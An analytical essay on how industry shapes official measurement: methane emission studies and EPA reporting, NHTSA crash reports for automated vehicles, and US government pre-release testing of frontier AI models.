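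The 1996 team looked for bias by checking whether emissions varied with features such as the type of station, and corrected for any type that its sample over-represented. This method works only for features that are recorded nationally, so it could not correct for stuck valves, which nobody counts nationally. Harrison and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their analysis reduced the effect of outliers. This is often good practice, but in the example the outliers account for two-thirds of the methane.

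### The University of Texas study

By the 2010s hydraulic fracturing had transformed gas production, and the 1996 factors were old. David Allen of the University of Texas led a new study funded by nine gas companies and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group. *Measurements of Methane Emissions at Natural Gas Production Sites in the United States* (Allen et al., 2013) covered 190 sites belonging to the nine companies. Wells were in normal production at 150 of the sites, and crews were finishing, clearing or repairing wells at the other 40.

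The team estimated that about 0.42% of gas escaped during production, slightly less than the EPA's inventory implied. Emissions from new wells as crews finished them were far lower than the EPA had assumed, but emissions from pneumatic devices were higher. The paper acknowledged that its margin of error did not account for whether the nine companies, all volunteers, were typical.

In 2015 Touché Howard, an engineer who had helped develop the type of instrument the team used, argued that the instrument had missed large leaks. It is a descendant of the "Hi-Flow" sampler developed for the 1996 study, and it sucks in the air around a leak and measures the flow and the concentration of gas. It has one sensor for low concentrations and another for concentrations above about 5%. If it fails to switch to the second sensor, a large leak registers as a small one.

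Howard pointed out that the team had found suspiciously few large leaks at sites where the gas was less than 91% methane, which is where the switch was most likely to fail. The team's own instrument had also failed in later tests. At some sites the researchers had released a tracer gas and measured it downwind together with the methane. Howard used these results to calculate that the sampler's readings were three to five times too low. He thought the fault might affect 41% of the national estimate.

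Allen's team replied that it had used several independent methods alongside the sampler, which did not point to a failure large enough to change its conclusions. The two sides disagreed partly about what the same cross-checks meant. Howard had good evidence that the sampler could fail, but how much this affected the national figure is less certain. Measuring the sites again with another instrument would not have settled that question, because the leaks would have changed by then.

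### Measurements from the road, the air and space

In *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated emissions from whole sites instead of individual valves. They used existing ground-based measurements, often taken downwind, which capture everything a site emits, including unlisted leaks. They scaled these up to the whole country and compared the results with aircraft measurements over areas that produced about 30% of US gas.

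A team led by EDF scientists, with Allen as a co-author, estimated that the US oil and gas industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of gas production. This was about 60% more than the EPA's inventory. The team thought the most likely reason was that the inventory missed emissions when equipment was not working normally.

Later studies have found gaps of very different sizes between their estimates and the government's inventory. *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined measurements from flights over six producing regions and estimated that about 3% of the gas escaped, roughly three times the inventory's rate. Regional rates ranged from under 1% to over 9%. In most of the aerial surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for at least half of well-site emissions. But Nesser et al. (2024) used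 2019 satellite data for the contiguous United States and estimated that oil and gas emissions were only about 12% above the inventory.

Aircraft and satellites are good at finding large plumes but tend to miss small ones. Williams and colleagues (2025) therefore used sensitive measurements of individual facilities to estimate national emissions of 14.6 million tonnes for 2021. They attributed about 70% of this to facilities emitting less than 100 kilograms an hour, many of which emit too little for a satellite to detect. If they are right, rare large sources matter less than in the invented example, and the inventory's averages for ordinary sites must also be too low. In June 2025 EDF lost contact with MethaneSAT, a satellite it had launched the year before to measure both large plumes and the scattered emissions from whole oil and gas basins.

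### Method or influence?

A low estimate is weak evidence of interference, because three out of four honest random samples in the example would also be too low. Ten independent studies of 30 sites would all give low estimates by chance only about 5% of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation for that result. But the real studies were not fully independent, because several used similar instruments and most needed the companies' permission to enter the sites.

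The sampler's fault was an error of method, as is multiplying an average by an equipment count. Either would affect a study funded entirely by environmental groups just as badly. Industry's influence came from its control of access, because companies decided whether to take part and, in the 1996 study, which sites to offer. Errors of method are hard to separate from errors caused by this control because both leave out sites where something has gone wrong.

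One way to separate them would be to use the same instrument at randomly chosen sites, visited without notice, and at sites that operators had picked. Judging by the published evidence, method explains most of the gap. The 1996 team published the weaknesses of its sampling, and nothing in its account suggests that companies deliberately hid bad sites. Outsiders can check emissions figures like these from an aircraft, whereas critics of the AGA's gas reserve figures had to go to court to get the companies' own estimates.

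ICF International's *Finding the Facts on Methane Emissions* (2016), a research guide prepared for the industry's Natural Gas Council, includes a note in which its sponsors warn against basing policy on any single study. That advice was sound, and it applied equally to the 1996 study, on which the inventory had depended for years.

### The plan to end federal reporting

The EPA also collects figures from individual companies through its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covers about 8,200 large emitters. The part for oil and gas, known as Subpart W, dates from 2010. The EPA tightened it in May 2024, and from January 2025 companies had to include very large leaks and some equipment that the rule had left out. The change could also affect what companies owed, because Congress had created a charge on methane above certain limits, based on the reported figures. That charge is now on hold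 until 2034.

Companies expected the revision to raise their reported methane emissions. In *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, Santarsiero (2026) quotes an energy analyst who told a private trade meeting in 2023 that the revision would be a "major PR headache". One consultant predicted that some companies would report four to ten times as much methane, while another expected an increase of about 16%. Industry groups sued, but the case is on hold.

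EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), published that September, went much further than the industry's lawsuit. It proposed to end reporting for most types of source, including local gas distribution, and to suspend the rest of Subpart W until the 2034 reporting year. The agency estimated that this would save $303 million a year.

By early November 2026, the EPA had not finalized the repeal. In February it had moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March to the end of October. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) noted that the agency expected to have finished the repeal by then. On 8 October, the EPA postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, because it wanted more time to consider over 50,000 comments and its electronic reporting system was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay on 22 October.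 That month, the EPA's head said the agency had not decided what a final rule would cover, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. Reporting therefore remains a legal requirement, but the 2025 figures are now due a year late.

The industry was divided, and many of the largest companies wanted reporting to continue. Resilience's *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026), a republished version of Santarsiero's article, describes the positions of companies and trade groups.

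| Group | Position on the reporting programme |
|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, Shell, the American Petroleum Institute, the AGA, the American Exploration & Production Council and the US Chamber of Commerce | Keep it and improve it; the trade groups also wanted looser methane rules |
| Ohio Oil and Gas Association | Keep it, but make it voluntary |
| Independent Petroleum Association of America | Objected to the burden of the 2024 methane rules on small wells |
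| Continental Resources and the Domestic Energy Producers Alliance | End it |

The large companies had practical reasons for wanting to keep the reporting programme. Investors ask for emissions data, and the American Petroleum Institute said the programme helped companies claim tax credits, such as those for capturing carbon. Some foreign buyers want proof that gas is "lower carbon", and one Republican and one Democratic senator warned that repeal could hurt energy exports. The American Gas Association wrote that official data let it show how far gas utilities had cut their emissions, but the EPA's proposal would have permanently ended reporting by those utilities.

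The Independent Petroleum Association argued that thousands of small producers would have to spend heavily on calculations just to confirm that they fell below the reporting threshold. The complaint about cost is fair, but exempting these producers' low-output wells could leave out a large share of the emissions. According to studies that Santarsiero cites, the wells produce about 6% of US oil and gas but emit roughly half of the industry's methane.

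Some companies that favoured reporting still opposed letting outsiders find their leaks. The Super Emitter Program, created in 2024, lets certified third parties report very large leaks they detect with satellites and other tools, and requires operators to investigate. The American Exploration & Production Council said in 2024 that the programme served "an important function", but objected to the mandatory follow-up. A year later, it asked the EPA to drop the programme from all requirements. The EPA proposed to abolish it on 29 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane Standards*.

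Four days before President Trump took office in 2025, the AGA asked his EPA transition team to let companies make more use of their own emission factors and of advanced measurement. Santarsiero treats this as a request for weaker oversight. The change could equally produce better figures, because a company that measures all its sites, or a large enough random sample, will learn more about their emissions than it could from a national average. But if the company picks which sites to measure, its factor will have the same weakness as the 1996 factors, and outsiders will need to know how it chose the sites.

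## Crash reports from automated vehicles

Serious car crashes are easier to count than methane leaks because they usually leave witnesses and a damaged car, but often only the manufacturer has the data to show whether software was driving. In June 2021 the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring reports of crashes in which an automated system was in use, under its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). Before that, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the agency had few timely sources of crash reports, which varied by manufacturer. The order came years before any state required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents.

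Firms must report these crashes, unlike the factories that received the waste-water questionnaire in the 1960s, which did not have to answer. The version of the order now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

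### Which crashes count

The order applies only to the firms that NHTSA has served with it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, operators of driverless taxis, and suppliers such as Nvidia. It does not require car owners to report anything.

A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system asks, while at Levels 4 and 5 everyone in the car can be a passenger. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel still counts as automated.

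A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, or if the driver tried to engage it and failed. Without such a window, crashes in which the software disengaged two seconds before impact would be missing from the data. The reporting deadline runs from when a firm has "notice" of the crash, and a newspaper story or a lawsuit counts as notice even if the firm has not verified it.

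### Cruise's report of the San Francisco crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The order at that time gave firms one day to report a serious crash and ten days to update the report. Cruise filed both reports without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff had planned to rely on the video to inform officials, but a poor internet connection disrupted it at some meetings, and nobody explained what the officials had missed. The law firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to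 regulators, and did not find a deliberate plan to mislead them. The poor connection does not excuse the omission from the written reports, where Cruise could have disclosed the dragging in one sentence.

California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the department the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

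In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, about 1% of the maximum penalty under the present order. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's utilities commission had already fined it $112,500. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was probably small compared with what Cruise lost when its permits were suspended. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December, though it cited cost and competition.

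The written order gave NHTSA and the prosecutors a specific violation to punish. But it did not reveal the omission, and anyone who relied on Cruise's first two reports would have missed the worst part of the crash.

### The 2025 amendment

In December 2024, Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to drop the order. Tesla opposed the order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars helping to elect Trump. According to the Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2024), Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes, most of the total, and the data had led to three federal investigations of the company. Digital Trends' *Trump team in sync with Tesla on ending crash-reporting requirements, report says* noted that the transition team's document called the data collection "excessive". People familiar with Tesla's thinking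 told Reuters that the company believed NHTSA presented the figures misleadingly, and that Tesla looked worse than its competitors because it reported better data. Reuters could not establish whether Musk had any part in the recommendation.

In April 2025 NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order but eased it. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, says the order's basic structure survived despite talk of repeal.

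| Worst result of the crash | System | Deadline before 16 June 2025 | Deadline since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Both | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Automated | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Level 2 | 1 day | No report |
| Damage over $1,000 | Automated | 15th of next month | 15th of next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, automated car crashed alone or hit something | Automated | 15th of next month | 15th of next month |
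| Damage of $1,000 or less, another vehicle hit the automated car | Automated | 15th of next month | No report |

Manufacturers no longer have to report a crash in which, for example, a driver using Level 2 assistance hits a barrier and wrecks the car, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. Robotaxi companies no longer have to report aminor collision, such as another driver bumping their car from behind and causing $800 in damage. The second exemption could hide a fault, because a car that brakes for no reason tends to get hit from behind. NHTSA accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still, but says that serious cases remain reportable and that minor bumps seldom give it anything to act on.

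Other changes reduced paperwork with little loss of information. Firms no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, update a report when nothing has changed, or report a crash that another firm has already reported.

The tow-away exemption probably helps Tesla most, since it files most of the Level 2 reports. Together with the transition team's recommendation, this looks like influence, but NHTSA says it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations, which is a sensible way to shorten a form. The agency could support that claim by publishing how many past investigations had relied on Level 2 crashes in which the car only needed a tow. It had also accepted some of the industry's requests in its 2023 amendment, under the previous administration, according to Ballard Spahr. Consumer Reports, a consumer group that tests products, welcomed the order's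 survival but objected to the exemptions and said NHTSA had done little about firms that underreported crashes.

### Do cars with better data look worse?

Tesla's complaint about its competitors should be tested properly. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives crash data automatically from its cars (telemetry) and learns of 95. The other relies on customers, lawyers and newspapers, and learns of 20. If both report every crash they know about, the first will appear almost five times as dangerous.

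There is good evidence that access to crash data affects reporting, and NHTSA warns users of its data that it may. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a finding by federal crash investigators that Ford learned of one fatal crash from social media, two weeks after it happened. The order defines notice broadly, but that doesn't help when a company receives no notice of a crash. A National Public Radio report on MPR News (2025) notes that Tesla also has more cars on the road with these systems.

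Fatal crashes provide a rough check on how much of Tesla's lead in reported crashes is due to telemetry. Police and reporters usually attend them, so a carmaker without telemetry should miss a smaller share of them than of other crashes. If telemetry explained most of Tesla's lead, Tesla's share of fatal crashes should be clearly lower than its share of all crashes. By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of just over 2,600 reported Level 2 crashes, or about 88%, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. The Drive's *Trump Admin Plans to End Crash Reporting for Self-Driving Cars* cites a Reuters count in which Tesla's share of fatal crashes through October 2024 was also a little over 88%.

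Telemetry is probably not the main reason for Tesla's high count, although the dates differ, the number of fatal crashes is small, and the Ford case shows that a carmaker can miss even a death. The main reason could be the size of Tesla's fleet or a higher crash rate, and the reports aren't enough to tell which. Even if Tesla is entirely right about telemetry, the remedy could be to get fuller reports from the other carmakers.

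On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with crash-reporting rules, according to the agency's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025). Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of notice. The public crash count was too low until these reports arrived. Many came in a single batch and others on a rolling basis (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

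NHTSA wrote to Tesla for information on 25 September, and again on 10 October in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The agency does not appear to have published a finding or penalty since, so the inquiry was probably still open in late 2026.

### Narratives the public could not read

Firms can ask NHTSA to withhold three answers as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written description of the crash. NHTSA still sees the full text. Firms must bracket the words in the narrative that they consider secret, and NHTSA tells them to keep these claims narrow.

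For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold its crash narratives completely, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars. Waymo and Zoox, two rival robotaxi companies, published full descriptions. The public file showed that one Tesla robotaxi had hit a cyclist and another had hit an animal at 27 miles an hour, but not how either crash happened. In 2023, before Tesla's robotaxis were in service, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings told a House subcommittee that redactions seemed to cover more than business secrets, Torque News reported.

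In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives. Electrek interpreted them as showing that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, so the secrecy had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two cars had crashed while a remote operator was driving them. Someone who had only the crash count would have blamed the software for those two crashes instead of examining the remote driving.

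A narrative could contain a real secret, such as how the software classified an object, but the company could protect it by putting brackets around that phrase. Tesla's competitors published their narratives, so it is hard to believe that every word of Tesla's 17 was sensitive. Cruise should have described the dragging in San Francisco in this same field. If it had done so honestly and claimed confidentiality, NHTSA would have known within a day, but the public might still have had to learn of it from someone else.

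### Crashes without miles

The order requires reports of crashes but not of miles driven, so even a complete list of crashes doesn't show which cars are safest. A fleet with 50 crashes in 100 million miles would have five times as many crashes as a fleet with 10 in 5 million, but only a quarter of the crash rate (0.5 per million miles against 2).

The companies hold the mileage data and choose what to publish. AVIA, a trade association for driverless vehicles, has put its members' total at more than 145 million miles. For Waymo alone, Fortune (2026) gave more than 127 million, while Electrek gave more than 25 million, which was presumably out of date. If Waymo had 100 crashes, its rate would be about 0.8 per million miles using Fortune's figure and 4 using Electrek's. Electrek also calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed at nearly ten times the rate of human drivers, but such comparisons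 are unreliable because robotaxi companies have to report minor collisions that most human drivers would never report.

Tesla publishes its own crash rate for Autopilot, which was one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025. Such rates depend heavily on where people use the system. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in towns, and a driver-assistance system does exactly as well on each. If 90% of the system's miles are on motorways, its overall rate will be 1.3 crashes per million miles. Human drivers who split their miles evenly between motorways and towns will have a rate of 2.5, so the system will look almost twice as safe even though it is equally safe on each type of road. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data.

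A fair comparison of crash rates would need miles driven by type of road and the same definition of a crash for every fleet. Robotaxi operators should be able to report the mileage without difficulty, since they track every car. A carmaker without telemetry may not know how far its customers drive with Level 2 assistance switched on.

### The order in 2026

The order needs clearance from the White House budget office, as the waste-water inventory did. The last approval, from March 2023, was for three years, so NHTSA invited comments on a renewal in March 2026. This time the objections were public, and NHTSA published its replies in May in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

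The carmakers' main trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected to keeping the order in its current form, arguing that NHTSA had underestimated the work involved. NHTSA estimated two hours for each report and 19,208 hours a year in total, down from 31,319 under the old rules. The Alliance said companies also have to check crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Under an older reporting system, carmakers had received about 18,000 claims and notices of crashes a year. If each took 15 minutes to check, the extra work would come to 4,500 hours a year, or about 42 hours for each firm on NHTSA's list. The largest carmakers would have much more to do, but the burden does not look crushing.

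NHTSA left the order unchanged. Its notice responds to the Alliance's requests and to suggestions from other commenters.

| Request | NHTSA's reply |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting Level 2 reports | No, they have informed numerous investigations |
| Cover only systems engaged in the last 5 seconds, as in a European rule | No, drivers need time to take over and may be confused about who is driving |
| Allow five business days for serious crashes | No, firms can update their reports later |
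| Collect total mileage | No, it would change the order's purpose and add to the burden |
| Collect near misses | No, it would add to the burden |
| Have someone verify the reports | No, it would delay them |

The Alliance's proposed five-second window would have excluded crashes that are reportable now, such as those in which software hands back control eight seconds before impact.

The Alliance also complained that the data were of limited use without the number of vehicles or miles driven, yet it did not ask NHTSA to add either. NHTSA answered that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, was never meant for comparing companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. This approach is reasonable for finding a faulty brake or a bad software update, but it leaves the public with monthly crash counts that look like a ranking of companies and no official mileage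 to adjust them.

The two sides were closer on the need for a formal regulation. The Alliance said that a duty covering most new cars should come from one, and NHTSA plans to turn the order into one. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency withdrew a separate proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, had already described the order as the only working system that gives NHTSA timely, mandatory reports of this kind. The current order runs for three years from April 2025, so the duty to report will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it or finishes the regulation first.

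## Government evaluation of frontier AI capabilities

The US road-safety agency can crash-test a car and publish the results, but a government that wants to test an AI model before release has to ask the developer for it, because nobody else has a copy. Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law that requires developers to agree. Both have agencies that run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyber attack or biology.

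The US government tests frontier AI through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and in autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

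### Terms of access

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US centre (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Neither announcement included Meta. Since June 2026 the White House has had a separate system for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | White House framework, 2026 |
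|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time before release | No period fixed by law | No period fixed by law | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Versions without safeguards | Some developers have supplied them | Some developers have supplied them | Not disclosed |
| Publication | Stopped in June 2026 on White House orders | Publishes some results | Benchmark classified; agencies may share assessments with developers |

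Agencies need versions without safeguards to measure a model's skills because a released model refuses many dangerous requests. If a tester asks it how to break into a network and it refuses, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or is only declining to use it. The developer has to provide a version with the refusals and filters switched off. The agency also needs the version that customers will get so that it can measure the safeguards.

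Testers also need time to find the instructions and tools with which a model performs best. In a few days, they may have time only for a standard list of questions.

Voluntary access has the same weakness as the voluntary surveys of factories, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so no statistical correction can fill the gap if one stays out. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, including for safety testing.

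### The reporting rule of 2024

The US government came close to a compulsory system. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly for any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to within six months. Companies would have reported on their plans, security and safety test results.

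Developers would still have run the tests themselves and given the government their findings, not the models. The reporting threshold was also crude, since a company that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have had nothing to report, however good the model was at designing a virus. But the threshold was public, so anyone could have challenged it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the rule lapsed with it. Some technology investors had attacked the order, so industry may have contributed to the revocation. Objections to the rule can't have been the cause, because Republicans had promised to repeal the order in their July 2024 platform, two months before the bureau proposed the rule.

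### From 90 days to 30

In May 2026 the White House drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily give federal agencies their most powerful models up to 90 days before public release. One reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software by itself. The technology industry had substantial input into the draft, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other companies pushed to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

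Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. He said he "didn't like" the draft and that it could have been "a blocker". The Post reported that Musk, Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, had called Trump beforehand. Musk and Meta denied this and said the conversations came after the decision. Politico separately reported Sacks's call, citing a senior White House official.

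Sacks argued that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, because companies would be afraid to release a model without it. This is plausible, since a company that skipped the review would have to justify that decision if its model then did serious damage. He also said reviews could delay small updates, and officials replied that the draft did not cover those. His warning that a later president might use the system against companies was weaker, because a later president could write a harsher order even without this one.

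On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out compulsory licensing in almost the same words as the draft.

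The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the 90-day period ends at public release and the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model. If partners get the model 60 days before the public, the government can still start 90 days before public release. If they get it a week before, the government can start at most 37 days before public release. Both periods are also maximums, so a developer that gave the government its model for a single day would not violate the order.

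Industry's influence on the terms of testing is fairly well documented. Companies asked for a shorter testing period, at least one of their allies spoke to the president, and the next version shortened it. They didn't get the 14 days, however, and without the drafts from late May, nobody can establish how the White House settled on 30.

It is harder to show that industry influenced what the tests cover. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. Press reports describe the May draft as covering "dangerous capabilities" in general, which is too vague to establish whether anyone narrowed the scope.

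### A framework nobody outside can read

The order directed the agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Involving developers is defensible for the same reasons it was sensible to show the waste-water questionnaire to engineers. But the government kept minutes of the waste-water meetings, and readers can see which questions changed after industry objected. No comparable record of the AI framework's design is public.

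The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that, under the framework, companies should share previews of powerful models before release. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the text was still secret in September.

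The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September. The White House's cyber office then refused to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

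There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but they don't cover everything the government has withheld. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train a model on published questions. But the government could publish who attended the meetings with developers, or which companies had submitted models, without revealing any questions. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, the auditor that exposed the weaknesses in the gas reserve figures.

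*Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) found that technology companies shared policy groups' worries about secrecy. Developers can't plan a release around a threshold they can't see, and smaller firms are likely to know less than those that helped design the framework.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points to another weakness. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The order also lets developers help choose the trusted partners, for which there are no public criteria. A developer could use this to favour a friendly customer over a critical one, though there is no evidence that any has. The federation proposes published criteria and a check by federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which don't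 depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work.

### Who stopped CAISI's reports

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement about Microsoft, Google and Musk's company. CAISI kept testing models internally but was still publishing nothing in November.

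The evidence points to a dispute among officials as the cause of the halt, rather than to the developers, who have the most to lose from a bad report. The people who spoke to the Journal described a struggle between security officials, who wanted control of model testing, and colleagues who thought the order duplicated CAISI's work. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI's powers, and that same month it publicly called for the unit to have more money and responsibilities. Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, but his warning applied to any tester, and the Journal does not connect him with the halt.

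A developer can want a stronger CAISI partly because the alternative is evaluation by the NSA. OpenAI had worked with CAISI, a civilian body, since the Biden years, and analysts told the Journal that companies might fear delays if security officials judged their models risky.

Meanwhile, CAISI was losing its leaders. In April the White House asked a new director to resign within days of his appointment. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was forced out because of the administration's quarrel with that company. His successor left after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

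Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that CAISI might gain prominence and money. Outsiders would have trouble telling which prediction was right because no reports are coming out.

The administration also considered giving companies a formal role in regulating themselves. It circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the plan stalled.

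### Seats on advisory bodies

AI companies have had seats on nearly every federal body that gives advice about AI.

| Body | Subject of its advice | Industry members include |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | AI in defence and national security | Eric Schmidt (formerly Google, chair), Safra Catz (Oracle), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Moore (Google) |
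| National AI Advisory Committee, first members 2022 | Research, competitiveness, jobs and the national AI programme | James Manyika (Google), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Ashley Llorens (Microsoft), Swami Sivasubramanian (Amazon), Keith Strier (Nvidia), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Paula Goldman (Salesforce) |
| AI Safety and Security Board, Homeland Security, 2024–2025 | AI in critical infrastructure | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Arvind Krishna (IBM) |
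| AI Safety Institute Consortium, from 2024 | Guidelines for testing and risk management, including capability evaluations | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among more than 200 organisations |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, members named in 2026 | Science and technology in general | David Sacks (investor), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Larry Ellison (Oracle), Sergey Brin (Google), Lisa Su (AMD), Marc Andreessen (investor) |

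These lists are evidence that industry members had an opportunity to influence official tests. Only the consortium had model testing as its main business, and its members included universities and non-profit groups as well as developers. To show influence on a test, someone would have to find a recommendation from industry members and an official test that changed because of it. No published work has done this for any of the five bodies.

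The President's council may be a better case. According to AP, Trump has commissioned it to write a report on the risks of AI. Several members run or own large stakes in companies whose products the report will have to assess, which is a conflict of interest whatever they conclude. It would help to know who wrote the testing chapters and what the staff's first draft said.

### A company that wrote the government's test

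Industry influence on the content of a test is easiest to trace in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. The two had signed a research agreement in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected the 600 questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Many concern a procedure that could make either a useful material or a harmful one.

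Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. If his account is right, this was a normal division of labour for contracted research. Scale did much of the work on the questions, which gave it a real say in what the test measures. It also has interests in the result, because it sells services to AI developers and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could build more such tests in any field the government cared about.

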